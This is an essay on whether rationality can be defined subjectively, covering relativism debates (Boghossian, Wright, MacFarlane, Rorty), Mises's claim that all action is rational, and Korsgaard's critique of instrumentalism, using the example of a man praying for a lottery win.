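# Whether Rationality Can Be Defined as Subjective, and What Is Lost If It Is

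## What "rational for them" can mean

Rationality means believing and acting on good reasons. Calling someone irrational accuses them of a particular kind of mistake, such as believing something against the evidence or defeating their own plans. This differs from calling them unlucky, ignorant or wicked. The accusation presupposes a normative standard, a rule or measure for judging a belief, choice or action correct or mistaken. People sometimes reply that the belief or act was rational *for them*. Philosophers disagree about whether that reply answers the accusation, and economists, anthropologists and courts have faced versions of the same disagreement.

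*Rationality primer*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, offered a definition of a rational agent. In the comments, the post's author suggested that rationality might be a property that agents attribute to thoughts and behaviour. Rationality would then be subjective, because each agent's own understanding of it would help to determine what counts as rational. A commenter objected that this would leave little to say against a man who declares himself perfectly rational as he goes off to pray to Jesus for a lottery win. The author had also wanted some objective way to compare different people's understandings of rationality. The commenter replied that there seemed to be no point to the subjectivity once you had such a comparison.

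The man's case is realistic. Smietana reports on an online survey of 1,137 Americans that Lifeway Research ran in August 2014. Of those who pray, 21 percent had at some time prayed to win the lottery, and 83 percent thought that at least some of their prayers are answered. Smietana does not link the two figures, but it's safe to say that many people hold beliefs that would make such a prayer sensible to try.

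### Three readings of the reply

"Rational for him" can mean at least three things, and the man who prays fares differently under each.

On the subjective-input view, what is rational depends on the person's own beliefs, evidence and ends (what they want or aim at), but the same rule applies to everyone. Suppose the rule is to do what you believe will get you what you want. The man wants money and believes that God grants requests of this kind, so his prayer is rational by that rule. But if he thinks such prayers work only for people who hold a ticket, and he doesn't intend to buy one, he is irrational even if he considers himself rational.

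Whether the man counts as rational can depend on whether the input is his beliefs as they stand or the evidence he has. In *How Objective is Rationality?*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2005) prefers evidence. He defines being rational as doing what you have most apparent reason to do, where "apparent" means what the available evidence indicates, whether or not you notice it. This is still a subjective-input view, since evidence varies from person to person, but it requires the man to have adequate grounds for thinking that God grants lottery wins.

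The own-standards view lets the rule itself vary from person to person. If the man holds that a feeling of assurance during prayer settles what to believe and that statistics do not, he is rational as long as he keeps to that, while someone who accepts probability theory and says the same prayer may not be. The LessWrong author came close to this view by defining good reasoning according to one's "most trusted source", and the commenter asked what happens if that source is Jesus. Others can still criticize the man, but only from rules he accepts, which might include his church's teaching that gambling is a sin. The rule that you should keep to your own rules still seems to apply to everybody. Chappell, who finds rationality "by your own lights" far too weak, asks what we should say about someone who rejects that rule too.

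On the own-verdict view, a person is rational if he judges, or would judge on reflection, that nothing was wrong with his belief or choice. In the plain form of this view, the man is rational if he says he is. Chappell rejects this when he remarks that believing oneself rational does not make one so. The reflective form leaves more room for error, because the man might call himself rational on the way to church and take it back after an evening studying the odds. The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa has proposed a similar definition, based on whether people would stand by a choice once someone had explained the analysis to them.

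Actual theories don't always fit just one of these views. In *Working without a net*, Foley (1993) says that having rational opinions is a matter of meeting our own internal standards and making ourselves invulnerable to intellectual self-criticism. The part about standards sounds like the own-standards view, and the part about self-criticism sounds like the reflective own-verdict view. In a later passage, quoted in First Things' *Irrationality and Intellectual Flaws*, Foley requires opinions that can withstand "one's own, most severe critical scrutiny", though he accepts that a person could pass this test and still be massively wrong.

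Foley also treats this as one notion among many. According to a review of *Working Without a Net*, he thinks that a claim of rationality always involves some perspective and some set of goals, and that both can vary. The perspective could be the person's own after deep reflection, that of experts in the community, or that of a knowledgeable observer. The man at prayer might then be rational from his own reflective perspective and irrational from the experts', without contradiction. People disagree only when someone claims that one perspective is the one that matters for the purpose at hand.

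### Petrol for gin

A well-known case shows why the subjective-input view is harmless, at least in its general form. In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams (1979) describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes the petrol in front of him for gin. Williams finds it natural to say that the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although the man thinks he does. Yet if he drinks it, we can explain his action by what he wanted and believed, and Williams grants that "relative to his false belief" he acts rationally.

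A woman at the same table also wants gin but knows that the bottle holds petrol. It would be irrational for her to mix the drink as a way of getting gin. The same rule gives opposite verdicts for the two people only because their beliefs differ, much as one dosing table gives different doses for patients of different weights. Littlejohn, writing for the *Oxford Handbook of Reasons and Normativity*, treats this as the ordinary way for philosophers to talk. Whether a decision is rational depends largely on how things look from your perspective, and the option that would in fact be best may be one that it would be foolish to choose.

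A small change to the case shows how much further the other views go. Suppose the woman, knowing all this, mixes the petrol with tonic to get a gin and tonic, and says afterwards that there was nothing wrong with her choice. On the subjective-input view, she is irrational. On the own-verdict view, she is rational as long as she would stand by the remark. On the own-standards view, it depends on whether she accepts the rule about means and ends.

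Williams's theory is also subjective in another respect. He makes a person's reasons depend on the agent's "subjective motivational set", which contains desires but also loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction. If nothing in the set is relevant to an act, the person has no reason to do it. But a person can be wrong about his own reasons, as the drinker is, because a desire gives no reason for an act if the belief that the act would serve it is false. He can also have reasons that he doesn't know about. So a person can misapply a standard even if it depends entirely on his own ends.

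### Coherence, reasons, and what is under assessment

The drinker can act rationally and yet have no reason to do what he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) separates two questions that people confuse when they ask what it would be rational to do. The first is whether a person's beliefs, intentions and preferences cohere, whatever their content. The second is what reasons the person has, meaning the considerations that count in favour of a belief or an action. Drinking coheres with what the man believes and wants, but nothing counts in favour of it. The prayer for a lottery win also coheres with the other man's beliefs, but whether he has reason to pray depends on whether praying helps, or on whether his evidence suggests that it does.

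A person's ends can also create a gap between what is coherent for them to do and what they ought to do. The encyclopedia's example is a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button will do it. Pressing the button would be perfectly coherent. If reasons come from desires, he also ought to press it, but if they come from what is valuable independently of anyone's desires, he presumably ought not to.

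In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Structural Rationality* (2023), Kiesewetter and Worsnip call coherence "structural" rationality and responsiveness to reasons "substantive" rationality. A person is structurally irrational if she intends to shop for groceries today and believes that she must get on her bike now to do so, but does not intend to get on it. Someone who bets his life savings on a horse race or believes in astrology need not be incoherent. When we call him irrational, we mean that there are strong reasons against what he does or believes.

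The structural charge has the practical advantage that people can agree on it without agreeing about ends or facts. A believer and an atheist can both see that something is wrong with a man who intends to enter tonight's draw, believes he must buy a ticket by six, and doesn't intend to buy one. They would have to argue about whether it is reasonable to expect help from God.

Some philosophers would reserve the word "rationality" for coherence alone. Kiesewetter and Worsnip discuss a case from John Broome in which Lois doesn't know that the fish in front of her contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason for her not to eat the fish, but she isn't irrational if she eats it, which suggests that rationality can't consist in responding to reasons. Defenders of substantive rationality answer that it requires responding only to the reasons that a person's evidence makes available. Eating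 the fish may therefore be rational for Lois on either account. Fogal and Worsnip argue in *Which Reasons?* that the distinction between coherence and reasonableness is deep and that a theory of rationality needs both.

What "rational for them" means also depends on what is being called rational. Broome observes in *Rationality* that people apply the word to beliefs, acts, conversations and even traffic schemes as well as to persons, and he takes the rationality of persons to be basic. The man in the forum comment declared *himself* perfectly rational, which is a much larger claim than that his prayer made sense.

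Plantinga, in *Bayesian Coherentism and Rationality*, gives an example of sensible action based on a mad belief. A friend wraps his head in cotton batting, wears an oversize football helmet, and refuses to walk under oak trees when acorns are falling, because a brain disorder has convinced him that his head is made of glass. Someone who says "it's rational for him" about the helmet may be right, given his belief, but may then say the same about the belief itself without noticing the shift. Plantinga adds that the belief might even pass Foley's test, since it could be so deeply ingrained that no amount of reflection would change it.

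### Stipulating a meaning and taking over a word

A writer can stipulate that "rational" means "approved by the agent on reflection" without saying anything false, but that doesn't settle very much. In *What Do I Mean By "Rationality"?*, Yudkowsky uses the word for both systematically improving the accuracy of one's beliefs and systematically achieving one's values. But he denies that a definition can decide any question about how to think. Defining the word a particular way, he writes, "doesn't support an answer, but merely presumes one". He invites readers to replace every "rational" in the essay with "foozal", since the essay should lose nothing if its subject was good thinking all along.

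The same substitution works on the reply "it was rational for him". Say a critic calls the man with the lottery prayer irrational, meaning that his belief goes against the evidence. A defender answers that he is rational, meaning that he stands by the belief on reflection. Both can be right. The critic can give up the word "rational" and say instead that the man isn't foozal, and the complaint is unchanged. To answer it, the defender has to offer a redefinition, which goes beyond a stipulation by claiming that the new meaning can serve the purposes people had for the old one.

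Alston (1989), in *Foley's Theory of Epistemic Rationality*, took roughly this approach to an earlier version of Foley's theory. Foley had conceded that he had no argument for treating his subjective perspective as intrinsically more appropriate than others, and that calling it "purely epistemic" was a stipulation. Alston accepted this and asked what each conception of rationality was good for, rather than which was correct. He concluded that Foley's measures how far a person's beliefs meet that person's own deepest standards, and he thought this was of minor interest to anyone who cares about truth.

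The usefulness of any subjective account of rationality depends on what people use the word "rational" for. There are at least five uses to check.

People use the word "rational" to criticise, as when they tell the man that his prayer, or the belief behind it, is a mistake. They also use it to advise. Alston remarks in a footnote that he would feel misled if someone told him what it was rational for a person to believe about the worth of an investment, and turned out to be reporting what that person would conclude by his own "weird standards". People also use the word when they deliberate, and then the speaker and the listener are the same person. A man who wonders whether to pray, to save or to buy a ticket is asking what he has reason to do, before he has any verdict of his own to report.

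Explanation usually comes after the event. The drinker poured the petrol because he wanted gin and thought the petrol was gin, and Williams points out that the explanation has the same form even though the belief is false. Interpretation is needed when one doesn't yet know what a person believes or wants. An onlooker who sees a man kneeling with a lottery ticket tries out beliefs and wishes that would make sense of the kneeling. The usual rule is the principle of charity. In the version that Lander University teaches, one chooses the most cogent reading available and criticises it only after understanding it. In refined versions, the interpreter tries to maximise either truth or intelligibility.

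A meaning that suits one of these uses may not suit another. Someone explaining why the man drank petrol needs the meaning "rational relative to his false belief", but a friend sitting next to him needs to say that he shouldn't drink it.

People want a subjective account for several reasons. Some want tolerance, because calling others irrational for believing differently has often been a way of looking down on them. Some want respect for choice, because they think a person's ends are their own business and outsiders have no authority to judge them. Others doubt that neutral standards exist. *Rationality and Judgment* (2002) reports one argument for this doubt, which holds that every rule needs a further rule to justify it unless some rules are self-evident, and that nobody has found any that are. Social scientists may want a value-free concept so they can explain conduct without judging it,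 and the economist Ludwig von Mises even defined all human action as rational.

These motives don't all require the same view. Tolerance towards someone who grew up with different evidence requires only the subjective-input view. Doubt about neutral standards, if it is sound, applies to the rule itself.

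## Arguments over whether relativism about rationality defeats itself

Doubt about neutral standards leads some people to relativism about rationality, the view that standards of rationality hold only relative to a person, culture or framework, and none is correct for all. Since Plato, critics have objected that nobody can defend such a view without contradicting it. This objection matters most for the own-standards view, on which the rule itself varies.

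### No neutral ground

The usual example is the dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine over whether the Earth goes round the sun. Galileo argued from what he saw through his telescope, and Bellarmine argued from Scripture, so they disagreed about what counts as evidence as well as about the heavens. In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), the philosopher Richard Rorty described each man as working within a "grid" that determined in advance what sort of evidence there could be, and he thought that we share Galileo's grid because Galileo won.

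Neither man could defend his grid without using it. Bellarmine could cite the Bible in support of the Bible, and Galileo could check his eyesight only by looking at things. Howard Sankey, who isn't a relativist, thinks relativists can build their best argument on this point. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism* explains, he starts with any norm for justifying beliefs. You can defend it by appeal to another norm, which needs its own defence, or by appeal to itself, which is circular. This is true of every norm, so none is better justified than any other. Local norms can still justify local beliefs, but there is no other kind of justification.

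Not every standard can pass its own test. Michael Williams, who states the argument on the relativist's behalf, requires that a framework be coherent and not undermine itself. Believing whatever one's horoscope says, for example, would fail as a standard if the horoscope said to ignore horoscopes. But Galileo's and Bellarmine's standards might both pass, and then neither man would have a further argument that the other must accept.

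Harvey Siegel labels the step from there to relativism "No Neutrality, Therefore Relativism", and the encyclopedia points out that the argument isn't valid as it stands. Two people may have no neutral way to settle a dispute even though one of them is right. Steven Hales tries to repair the argument by elimination. The parties can argue until one gives in, compromise, look for an ambiguity, accept scepticism or adopt relativism. Hales finds relativism the most satisfactory of these. J. Adam Carter answers that a belief can be very good at ending a dispute and still be false.

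Carter and Markus Seidel also ask why the argument should lead to relativism rather than scepticism. This seems to me the more serious objection, because if every norm is equally unjustified, it's unclear how a norm can justify anything, even locally.

Reliabilists would reject the demand for a defence, because they hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not anyone can show that the process is reliable. If telescopes are reliable and Scripture isn't a reliable guide to astronomy, Galileo's belief is justified and Bellarmine's isn't. That would block the relativist's conclusion, but it gives Galileo nothing to say when Bellarmine asks for his reasons. The lack of neutral ground makes it hard to persuade people, but it doesn't follow that both sides are right.

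### Plato's argument against Protagoras

Protagoras held that man is the measure of all things. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, this means that things are for each person as they appear to that person, so the same wind can be cold for you and warm for me. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* lays out Plato's reply (171a–c) roughly as follows:

1. Most people believe that Protagoras's doctrine is false.
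2. Protagoras believes that it is true.
3. By his own doctrine, Protagoras must believe that his opponents' view is true.
4. Therefore, Protagoras must believe that his own doctrine is false.

The first two premises are only claims about what people think. The third is faulty because the doctrine implies only that the opponents' view is true *for them*. With those words restored, the conclusion is that Protagoras must believe his doctrine is false for his opponents. He can accept this and still hold that it is true for him. Plato gets a contradiction only by dropping "for them", which assumes that whatever is true for someone is simply true, and Protagoras denies that. The encyclopedia cites Myles Burnyeat for the objection that Plato begs the question here.

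Plato's argument does work against the cruder doctrine that every appearance is true without qualification, which the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus attributed to Protagoras. It appears to many people that some appearances are false. If the doctrine were true, that appearance would be true too, so some appearances would be false, which contradicts the doctrine.

The qualified version avoids defeating itself, but it makes it hard to see why Protagoras should argue with people who reject relativism. If relativism is false for them, they aren't making a mistake. Socrates asks earlier in the dialogue why anyone should pay Protagoras large fees to teach. Protagoras could still try to turn his listeners into people for whom relativism is true, but arguing normally means showing others that they are wrong.

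The encyclopedia describes a more sensible version, on which a claim is true by a person's framework if she would believe it after reasoning cogently by her own standards with full relevant information. People can then be wrong by their own standards, and Protagoras can tell an opponent that her standards lead to relativism. But they may not lead there, and an opponent who thinks that truth is the same for everyone may not share enough of Protagoras's standards for the argument to start.

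Relativism about rationality claims less than Protagoras's relativism about truth. A relativist about rationality can say without contradiction that standards of rationality are relative and that this is true for everyone. But any reason he gives for believing it is good only by some standards, and a person with other standards may be rational in rejecting relativism. The relativist can accept this, but then he can't criticise that person as irrational.

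### "True for X" and "rational for X"

Siegel doubts that "true for me" has a distinctive meaning. It would have to mean more than "I believe it" but less than "it is true", and he thinks relativists have had great difficulty finding a meaning in between. If a man says it's true for him that God grants lottery wins, we understand him well enough by taking him to mean that he believes it.

"Rational for X" fares better, because X can be wrong about whether a belief is rational. On the subjective-input view, she can be wrong about whether it fits her evidence, and on the own-standards view, about whether it meets her standards. A bookkeeper who accepts the rules of arithmetic but adds a column wrongly has a belief that fails her standards, though she thinks it meets them. Only the plain own-verdict view defines "rational for X" as "X thinks it rational".

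The own-standards view avoids that collapse only if X can be wrong about what her standards require. Frege and Husserl raised a related objection to psychologists who treated the rules of logic as products of the human mind. They argued that this would remove the difference between reasoning correctly and merely seeming to. A relativist who lets X's opinion settle what her standards require has the same problem. To avoid it, the relativist must accept that what those standards require is a fact that doesn't depend on X's opinion.

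### Boghossian's argument

Even if "rational for X" doesn't collapse, it may still have lost something. Paul Boghossian, a philosopher at New York University, argued in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006) that it would no longer evaluate anything. His target is relativism about epistemic justification, meaning the justification of beliefs. In *The Case against Epistemic Relativism* (2007), Boghossian restates the three claims he attributes to the relativist:

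- There are no absolute facts about what belief a piece of information justifies.
- When someone says that evidence E justifies belief B, we should take them to be saying that E justifies B *according to the epistemic system they accept*.
- There are many fundamentally different epistemic systems, and no facts make one more correct than another.

Relativists about justification model their proposal on physics. People once said simply that two events were simultaneous, but Einstein showed that events can be simultaneous only relative to a frame of reference. Anyone who wants to speak truly can add the frame to the claim. Relativists would similarly replace the claim that evidence justifies a belief with the claim that it does so according to a particular epistemic system, which is a set of general principles about what justifies what. Boghossian thinks that this replacement ruins claims about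 justification.

When Galileo says that his observations justify the Copernican theory, he is making a normative claim, one that counts in favour of believing the theory. The relativist replaces this claim with "according to the system I accept, my observations justify the Copernican theory". Bellarmine could agree with that without changing his mind about the theory, since he may already know what Galileo's system implies. In *Epistemic Relativism*, Boghossian calls the replacement "just a logical remark" about the system, with no normative force.

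Jussi Suikkanen (2024), as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raises a similar problem in ethics. A utilitarian and a Kantian disagree about whether to push one man off a footbridge to save five people. Both accept that pushing him is right by utilitarian standards and wrong by Kantian ones. If acts were right or wrong only relative to such standards, the two would have nothing left to disagree about.

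Boghossian's other main objection is about what it means to accept a system. Accepting a system most naturally means believing its principles, and a relativist can't believe the principles of his own system. A principle such as "if it looks to you as though there is a cat, and nothing you know counts against it, you are justified in believing that there is a cat" seems to be an absolute claim about when a belief is justified, and the relativist thinks that no such claim is ever simply true. The same problem doesn't arise in physics, because nobody has to endorse a frame of reference.

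Boghossian considers two replies a relativist could make. The principles might be incomplete statements, like "Tom is taller than…", but it's hard to see how anyone could accept an incomplete statement. Or they might be commands of the form "given this evidence, believe that". But evidence often permits a belief without requiring it, which commands don't capture well, and it's unclear what would make a command epistemic rather than moral or prudential.

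Gideon Rosen suggested that a command is epistemic for someone if they would drop it on finding that it led to unreliable beliefs. Boghossian replies that a command's reliability would then determine whether it is correct, which contradicts the relativist's third claim.

He also thinks the third claim has a problem even when taken by itself. Suppose one system includes the claim that certain evidence is enough to justify a belief, and another includes the denial of that claim. If there are no absolute facts about justification, the claim is false and its denial is true, so the two systems aren't equally correct.

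Relativists have tried to rescue the replacement strategy. Rosen proposed that if you accept a command that requires you to do something, you have a reason to do it. This would restore some force to the phrase "according to the system I accept". But the principle seems to hold for everyone, whatever system they accept, which makes it the kind of absolute fact about reasons that relativists wanted to avoid.

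Martin Kusch defends the strategy in *Epistemic replacement relativism defended* (2010), where he builds the standard into the predicate, so that selling people as slaves is "wrong-relative-to-the-moral-code-of" some group. I don't think this solves the problem about normative force, because a slave trader can agree that his trade is wrong-relative-to-the-moral-code-of the United Nations and keep trading.

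### Judging by a standard

Wright (2008), in *Fear of relativism?*, thinks that Boghossian has formulated relativism badly. The second claim confuses judging *by* a standard with judging *what a standard requires*. An atheist who studies canon law may be the best person to ask whether it allows a particular marriage, but she is judging only what the law requires. A bishop who refuses to perform the marriage is judging by the law, because he has a view about what the law requires and also accepts the law. Galileo likewise judges by a standard he accepts when he says that his observations justify Copernicus's view, but Boghossian's replacement makes him sound as if he is only reporting what a standard requires, as the atheist does.

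A relativist who takes this seriously should keep Galileo's claim as it is and make only its truth relative. The claim would be true by Galileo's standards and false by Bellarmine's, with no further fact about whether it is really true. John MacFarlane has done most to develop this kind of relativism. A rough comparison is "it is raining", if we treat it as the same claim everywhere, true in one city and false in another.

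In *Replies to Wright, MacFarlane and Sosa* (2008), Boghossian uses the comparison with reports of rain against the relativist. Someone in New York who says "it is raining" and someone in Chicago who says "it is not raining" aren't disagreeing. If Galileo and Bellarmine are each saying something true by their own standards, it's unclear why they would be disagreeing either.

Wright doesn't think the improved version helps the relativist much. If claims about justification are true only relative to standards, we can ask whether the standards themselves are true. If they are absolutely true, relativism is false. If they are true relative to further standards, a regress begins. If each is true relative to itself, every standard is true. The relativist's best answer is that standards are true relative to whatever standards the person assessing them accepts.

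Under relativism, you may be free to adopt a new standard that your present ones don't support, since nothing makes it incorrect. Adopting it means accepting it as true, and this can't mean true relative to your present standards, which don't support it. So the relativist needs another notion of truth, though it can be a thin one. He can then apply that notion to Galileo's claim as well, and relative truth becomes what Wright calls "an idle wheel". That leaves an older debate about whether we accept our basic standards without any rational constraint. Boghossian agrees with nearly all of this. He objects mainly to Wright's suggestion that relative truth expresses relativism better than Boghossian's own formulation did.

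### Was Bellarmine's system coherent?

Boghossian argued separately that Cardinal Bellarmine and Galileo didn't really have different systems. Bellarmine relied on his eyes to read the Bible, expected its text to be the same the next day, and drew deductions from it. So he accepted observation, induction and deduction, just as Galileo did. He also relied on observation of the heavens. Boghossian concluded that if Bellarmine was coherent, his trust in Scripture must have rested on ordinary evidence that it was the word of God. The two men would then have disagreed about that evidence rather than about what justifies a belief.

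MacFarlane, in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Bayes*, replies that this argument would also rule out holding both induction and observation as basic principles, since they sometimes conflict, and nobody accepts that conclusion. Each principle supports its conclusions only provisionally, and a person weighs those conclusions against one another. Someone who accepts revelation may want more instances before generalising against the Bible, or may trust his eyes a little less. I think MacFarlane is right that such a system can be coherent.

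MacFarlane also argues that principles such as induction are too vague to settle much. Under induction, you generalise once you have seen a pattern "often enough", but how often is enough depends on what else you believe. He therefore leans towards subjective Bayesianism, in which people can start with any probabilities they like but must all revise them by the same rule. Bellarmine starts out nearly certain of the Bible, so he needs stronger evidence than Galileo does, and he is "no less justified, given his starting points".

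Boghossian answers that what a person must know to apply a principle differs from what a theorist must know to see that it is correct. He thinks only the knowledge needed to apply it has to depend on experience. He also objects that if people could freely choose their starting probabilities, even the craziest beliefs could count as justified.

Whoever is right about that, MacFarlane's Bayesian is defending a very permissive subjective-input view rather than the own-standards view. Bellarmine's starting probabilities are inputs, and the same rule for revising probabilities applies to both him and Galileo.

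### Rorty, Putnam and local norms

Rorty's position is harder to classify. He held that there is nothing to say about truth or rationality beyond describing the procedures of justification that "a given society—*ours*—uses". In his view, whether a statement has warrant is a sociological matter, which one finds out by observing how the speaker's peers receive it. He refused the label "relativist" because he didn't think all beliefs are equally good, and preferred "ethnocentrism", meaning that we have only our own community's standards to judge by.

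Hilary Putnam thought that any attempt to define rationality by local norms defeats itself. In *Why Reason Can't Be Naturalized* (1982), he considers the thesis that a statement is rightly assertible only if the norms of modern Western culture make it so. Those norms contain no procedure for establishing the thesis. So if the thesis is correct, nobody can rightly assert it.

This argument applies the proposed test to the proposal itself, so unlike Plato's, it doesn't depend on dropping the qualifier "for them". Rorty's version has the same problem in a more practical form. Alessandra Tanesini remarks in *Epistemic Relativism* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2017) that philosophers have been as hostile to relativism as to scepticism. If warrant depends on how one's peers receive a claim, and Rorty's peers took his claim for relativism, then his claim did badly by its own test. He could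 answer that he was trying to change what they accepted, but then he can't say that his view was already warranted when he proposed it.

Dissenters in general have this problem. On Rorty's account, Galileo's claims lacked warrant among the churchmen who judged him and gained it as people came to accept them, even if his evidence stayed the same. The opposite case is a bad practice that everyone accepts. Vanderbilt University's *State of Scholarship Report* (2026) gives the example of augury, the ancient practice of predicting the future from the behaviour of birds. Augury had elaborate and widely accepted norms, and a prediction could satisfy them all without any real support. A similar question arose about the poison oracle of the Azande in Central Africa.

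### The dispute in 2026

The Vanderbilt University report on scholarship in the humanities and humanistic social sciences also revived the argument about relativism. The report, written by a committee that Boghossian chaired, called the intellectual case against relativism about knowledge "overwhelming". Leiter (2026), in *Boghossian Report, Appiah, and relativism, redux*, objected that several major philosophers have held views close to the one the report rejects. Rudolf Carnap thought we choose our basic linguistic frameworks on practical grounds. Hartry Field denies that epistemic norms can be correct or incorrect in any straightforward sense, though he thinks some serve our goals better than others.

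Boghossian replied that the report was criticising only the view that justification always depends on political or moral values. Leiter accepted that this narrower target excludes Carnap and Field. In *On the Subordination of Scholarship to Politics* (2026), an article for The Philosophers' Magazine, Boghossian restates Plato's argument against that target. If all justification depends on political values, then so does the justification for that thesis, and anyone with different values is free to reject it. Exempting the thesis itself would be odd, since it is much more contentious than the findings of chemistry.

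Jason Stanley objected that he had long defended a link between justification and practical interests, including political ones. This view is called pragmatic encroachment. Suppose you remember that the bank was open on a Saturday a few months ago. That may be enough for you to know that it opens on Saturdays if little depends on it, but not if being wrong would make a friend miss a rent payment.

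Boghossian answers that higher stakes mean you need more evidence, whichever conclusion you favour, and that they don't make a conclusion acceptable because it suits your politics. Stanley replies that this was only a toy model, and that on other versions practical interests can affect the evidence itself. Boghossian seems to be right, at least in the bank case, because the stakes are another input and the rule about them is the same for everyone.

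### Versions that survive

Alasdair MacIntyre observed that philosophers have refuted relativism many times, although a doctrine that really is refutable needs refuting only once. One reason for the repetition is that these arguments don't apply to some of the views called relativism.

Boghossian finds nothing incoherent in what he calls "absolutist relativism", which he illustrates with table manners. Slurping noodles is rude in the West, while in Japan it can be rude not to slurp them, but both judgements follow from a single rule that you should eat as the people around you do. The own-standards view can take the same form if it says that everyone ought to keep to the standards they accept. Plato's argument doesn't apply to that rule, because the rule isn't meant to be true only for some people. Accepting the rule isn't puzzling either, since one can simply believe it.

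A relativist who accepts one rule that binds everyone gives up much of what made relativism attractive. Part of its appeal was that it seemed strange for any rule to bind everyone, and hard to see how we could know of one. He now claims to know of one, and has to explain why there aren't more. Boghossian thinks ordinary reasoning about particular cases will usually turn up others, though the relativist's explanation may work in limited areas. Permissivism, the milder claim that the same evidence sometimes permits more than one belief, doesn't need relativism at all.

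The man who prays for a lottery win might reasonably let his congregation decide whether he should kneel or stand, because that may depend only on local custom. It's much less plausible that custom alone determines whether he has good grounds to expect the money.

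## Arguments that a standard must be possible to break

Relativists let standards vary, but a person can still fall short of their own standards, as a bookkeeper does by adding a column wrongly. Some definitions of rationality rule out even that kind of failure. Critics of such definitions raise the emptiness objection: if nothing, or almost nothing, counts as irrational, then we say nothing about something by calling it rational.

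### Mises and the science of action

In *Human Action*, Ludwig von Mises writes that human action is "necessarily always rational", and concludes that the phrase "rational action" is redundant. For Mises, the opposite of action is a bodily reaction that the person can't control. If a man swallows poison, his organs react whether he likes it or not, but taking an antidote is an action, so Mises counts it as rational.

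Mises wanted a science of choice that does not judge what people want. He objected to calling people irrational for giving up wealth or life for a religion or a nation, as though wanting food were more reasonable than wanting self-respect. He thought nobody could say what would make another person happier. A critic who claims to know is either imagining what he would want in the other person's place or demanding that the other person suit the critic. Mises concluded that economists should take final ends as given and ask only whether the means are fit for them.

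So far Mises's view is instrumentalism, the view that practical rationality consists only in taking suitable means to one's ends. But he doesn't call a bad choice of means irrational either. His example is the doctors of a century earlier, who treated cancer with methods that later doctors rejected. He says they were badly instructed and inefficient but not irrational, because they did their best.

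The subjective-input view leads to the same conclusion about those doctors. The two views differ on a doctor who knows the better treatment, wants above all to cure the patient, and gives the old treatment out of laziness. Most people would consider this doctor somewhat irrational. Mises holds that people always act to satisfy some desire of their own, so he would have to say that this doctor wanted to avoid effort more than to cure the patient.

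Mises accepted that his science consists of tautologies but denied that this made it useless. The Mises Institute's *The “Unuseful” Tautology* quotes his defence, which is that the concept of a right-angled triangle already contains Pythagoras's theorem, yet nobody denies that the theorem teaches us something. Mises thought that the concept of money contains the quantity theory of money in the same way, and that the many failed attempts before the theory show how hard it was to work out.

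A tautology can be informative. Pythagoras's theorem is useful to a builder because a triangle can fail to satisfy it. If the sides measure three, four and six metres, the corner isn't square. "All action is rational" similarly distinguishes taking an antidote from what the stomach does by itself, but it doesn't distinguish one action from another. That may be enough when we want to explain or interpret what someone was trying to do. It doesn't help with advice or deliberation, because a patient choosing between two treatments learns nothing from hearing that either choice will be rational.

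The loss is smaller than it looks, because Mises can still call a treatment unsuited to its purpose. Someone who replaced "irrational" with "unsuited" could make most of the usual criticisms. They could not criticize the lazy doctor this way, because Mises infers the doctor's purpose from the doctor's conduct, and the treatment suits that purpose.

### Being right and seeming right

The objection that Gottlob Frege and Edmund Husserl raised against psychological accounts of logic applies here too. In the introduction to *The Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), Frege imagined beings whose laws of thought contradicted ours. Someone who took logic to describe how people think could only record that these beings think one way and we think another. Frege said he would call their thinking a previously unknown kind of madness. He thought that a claim can't be made true by people taking it to be true,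 even if everyone does.

Edmund Husserl used the example of a calculating machine in his *Logical Investigations* (1900). The laws of mechanics explain why the machine produces its results, but they don't make those results correct. We can extend the example to a machine with a worn gear that prints 5 as the sum of 2 and 2. It obeys the laws of mechanics just as a working machine does. We can't identify the mistakes of a machine or a mind from a description of how it works alone.

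Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the best-known version of the point in section 258 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A man keeps a diary of a certain sensation by writing "S" on each day that he has it. He can't define the sign, so he fixes its meaning by concentrating on the feeling. Wittgenstein objects that the man has no way to tell whether he is using the sign correctly on later days. Whatever seems right to him will be right, so Wittgenstein concludes that we can't talk about "right" here.

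This argument applies directly to the plain own-verdict view, on which a man's prayer for a lottery win is rational for him if he thinks it is. One reply is that people can't be wrong about whether soup tastes good to them, yet a waiter still learns something by asking. Calling the prayer "rational for him" could likewise be informative even if he can't be wrong about it. But we would learn only that he approves of his prayer, which a critic who thinks it foolish already knew.

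The reflective version faces the same difficulty once the man reaches his final verdict. Suppose he studies the odds, misreads the table, and stands by his prayer. Someone who holds the reflective view can either accept that he is rational or say that he reflected badly. If they say he reflected badly, they are judging his reflection by a standard that doesn't come from his verdict.

### Korsgaard's argument

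Instrumentalism looks safe from all this, because people obviously do make a mess of getting what they want. Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argued that it isn't safe. Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher in the tradition of Kant, noticed that nearly everyone accepts the rule that we should take the means to our ends, and that hardly anyone asks why we should follow it. Her main target is the empiricist answer, which she finds in Hume. The argument runs roughly as follows:

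1. A rule can guide a person only if that person could fail to follow it.
2. A person's end is whatever she wants most.
3. What she wants most is whatever she in fact pursues.
4. So whatever she does, she is pursuing her end.
5. So the rule about means can't guide her, because anything she does counts as following it.

Suppose the man who intends to enter tonight's draw stays in his chair instead of buying the ticket. By the third premise, this shows that he wanted to sit more than he wanted to enter, and staying in his chair is an effective means to what he wanted more.

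In *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, Hubin (2001) doubts that Hume accepted the third premise, since Hume says that people sometimes choose means insufficient for their ends. But Hubin agrees that the premise would ruin an instrumentalist theory. He finds the same fault in the economic doctrine of revealed preference, if it defines what people prefer by what they choose.

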